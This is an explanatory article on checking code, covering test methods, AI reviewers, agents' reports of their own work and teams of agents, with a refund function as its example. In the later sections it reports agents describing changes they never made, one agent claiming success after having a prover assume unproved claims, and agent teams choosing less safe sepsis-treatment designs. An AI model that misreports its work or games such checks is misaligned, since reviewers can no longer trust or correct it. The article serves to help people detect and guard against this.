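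Mutation testing checks the tests, as PROBE did for SWE-bench Verified, by making small changes to the code that should cause a test to fail. If a tool deletes the call that writes to the ledger, `refund` still returns "ok" and tests that check only the return value still pass, which shows the team that it also needs to test the ledger's contents. Mutation testing is much weaker at finding omissions. `refund` has no code for recognising repeated requests, so the tool has nothing there to change.

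Static tools can flag the broad exception handler, the unused `request_id` and the function that nothing calls, but somebody then has to ask what each was for. Clone detectors often skip very short functions, so they could easily miss the second rounding routine. If the team suspects two routines do the same job, it can run both on random amounts. `round_amount` and `round_cents` differ on one in 20 amounts with three decimal places, so 60 random amounts have about a 95% chance of exposing the difference.

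A formal proof covers every refund amount and every earlier total, if the specification is right. AI models often get the specification wrong, as they did in SWE-Proof, so a person should read the postcondition before relying on the proof. The postcondition for the refund limit is a single line. Covering ledger failures and simultaneous requests requires a more elaborate formal model.

Human reviewers can question the specification itself. They might notice that it doesn't mention rounding or chargebacks, an omission that comparing the code with the specification could not reveal. Reading the code also finds problems that tests miss, as METR's study showed, but it is less reliable for finding faults that depend on a sequence of events.

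The table gives a judgement about this one function. The entries aren't measured detection rates.

| Check | Overpayment | Repeated payment | Hidden ledger error | Second rounding routine | Uncalled helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based tests | Yes | Yes, if identifiers repeat | No | Only if they compare both routines | No |
| Fault injection | No | Yes, by losing a reply and retrying | Yes | No | No |
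| Mutation testing | Unlikely | No | Points to a missing test | Points to a missing test | Points to a missing test |
| Static tools | Indirectly, through the uncalled helper | Indirectly, through the unused parameter | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Formal proof | Yes | If specified | If the model includes ledger failures | If specified | No |
| Human review | If the reviewer considers a second refund | If the reviewer looks for `request_id` | Likely | If the reviewer knows `round_cents` | Likely |

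A property-based test with fault injection covers the three faults that lose money or records, and takes perhaps a day's work. Static tools take almost no effort to add. A proof is harder to justify for one function, although it becomes easier to justify as agents reduce the work involved.

### AI reviewers

AI reviewers are cheap enough to run on every change, but the evidence on what they catch is mixed.

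Parris compared the AIRA scanner with the language model MiniMax-M2 and reports that the scanner found 44 problems for each one the model found. That ratio seems to come from a single folder of 28 files, where the scanner had 222 findings and the model had five. On a whole repository, the scanner had 3,297 findings and the model had none, but the prompt was cut short, so the model received only part of the code.

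Comparisons of single files are fairer. In two files the model passed every check that the scanner had marked as failed, but in a third it agreed with the scanner on five failed checks out of seven. Results from one model on three files can't be applied to AI reviewers in general.

AI help for human reviewers has had limited benefits too. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, cite research in which reviewers with AI assistance found more minor issues but no additional serious defects, and suggest that the assistance may draw attention towards easier problems. In one case they describe, conventional automation did better. After Google added the static analysis tool FindBugs to its review process, developers resolved over 1,000 of the issues it flagged.

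The best evidence for AI review comes from cases where a model had a precise question to answer or found something people could confirm. In SWE-Proof, for example, patches failed the hidden tests far less often when a stronger model had approved their specifications, and in Cognition's audit an agent found a security hole that maintainers had missed.

A reported fault is more useful than a clean verdict. If an AI reviewer reports that two refunds of 60.00 overpay the customer, a programmer can run them and find out. There is no such test for a report that the code is fine. Suppose 10% of changes are faulty, and a reviewer catches 60% of the faults and never raises a false alarm. Among the changes it approves, the faulty share is:

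> (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4.3%

The review more than halves the risk. But if the reviewer shares the author's blind spots and catches only 20% of the faults, 8.2% of the approved changes are still faulty. AI reviewers are worth using to look for faults, but a payment company shouldn't accept a change on their approval alone.

### Agents' reports of their own work

An agent's description of its change is often the first thing a reviewer reads. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found a serious mismatch in 406 (1.7%). In a manually reviewed sample of partial and serious mismatches, the most common problem, at 45.4%, was a description of changes the agent hadn't made.

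The 1.7% comes from an automatic score that missed some mismatches and flagged some accurate descriptions. In a validation sample, 74.2% of the flagged cases were real mismatches, and the score caught 54.8% of all real mismatches. If the same rates applied to the whole dataset, the true share would be about 2.4%.

Some of the mismatches were probably unfinished work. GitHub Copilot had the highest mismatch rate, 8.7%, and maintainers merged only 3.4% of its mismatched pull requests. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and for stock phrases announcing that the agent is starting work, both of which are easy to catch.

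A false claim about behaviour is more dangerous, and the score isn't designed to find one. The score compares the length of the description with the size of the change, and checks whether the types of file and task match. Suppose an agent describes `refund` as safe to retry when a retry would pay the customer twice. The description could still score well because it mentions the right file and the right kind of task.

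An agent may also report success it hasn't achieved. One of Philipp's agents did this after telling the prover to assume claims it couldn't prove. A team can guard against this by collecting evidence directly, for example by running the tests on its own server instead of accepting the agent's statement that they passed.

### Teams of agents

Dividing the work among several agents can leave nobody responsible for the whole system, even though it might seem to provide independent checks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model.

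In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, because catching 95% of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would mean treating at least 27 people, which brings the average to $1,445.

Teams of agents generally made less safe choices than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's gap on one task didn't predict its gap on the other.

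The teams ran the complete program on real data less often than the single agents did, so they discovered fewer of its harmful results. When they discovered one, they were less likely to fix it. These three differences accounted for 84% of the single agents' safety advantage on the sepsis task, but the link was much weaker on the news task.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most dependable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

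The experiments used only Claude models and measured how agents handled a forced trade-off, not how many bugs they left in ordinary code. But the same thing could plausibly happen in a payment system. If one agent writes the gateway code and another writes the ledger code, each can test its own part thoroughly while neither checks what happens if the ledger fails after the gateway has sent the refund. A company that uses agent teams should make one agent or person responsible for testing the whole refund, from the customer's request to the ledger entry.
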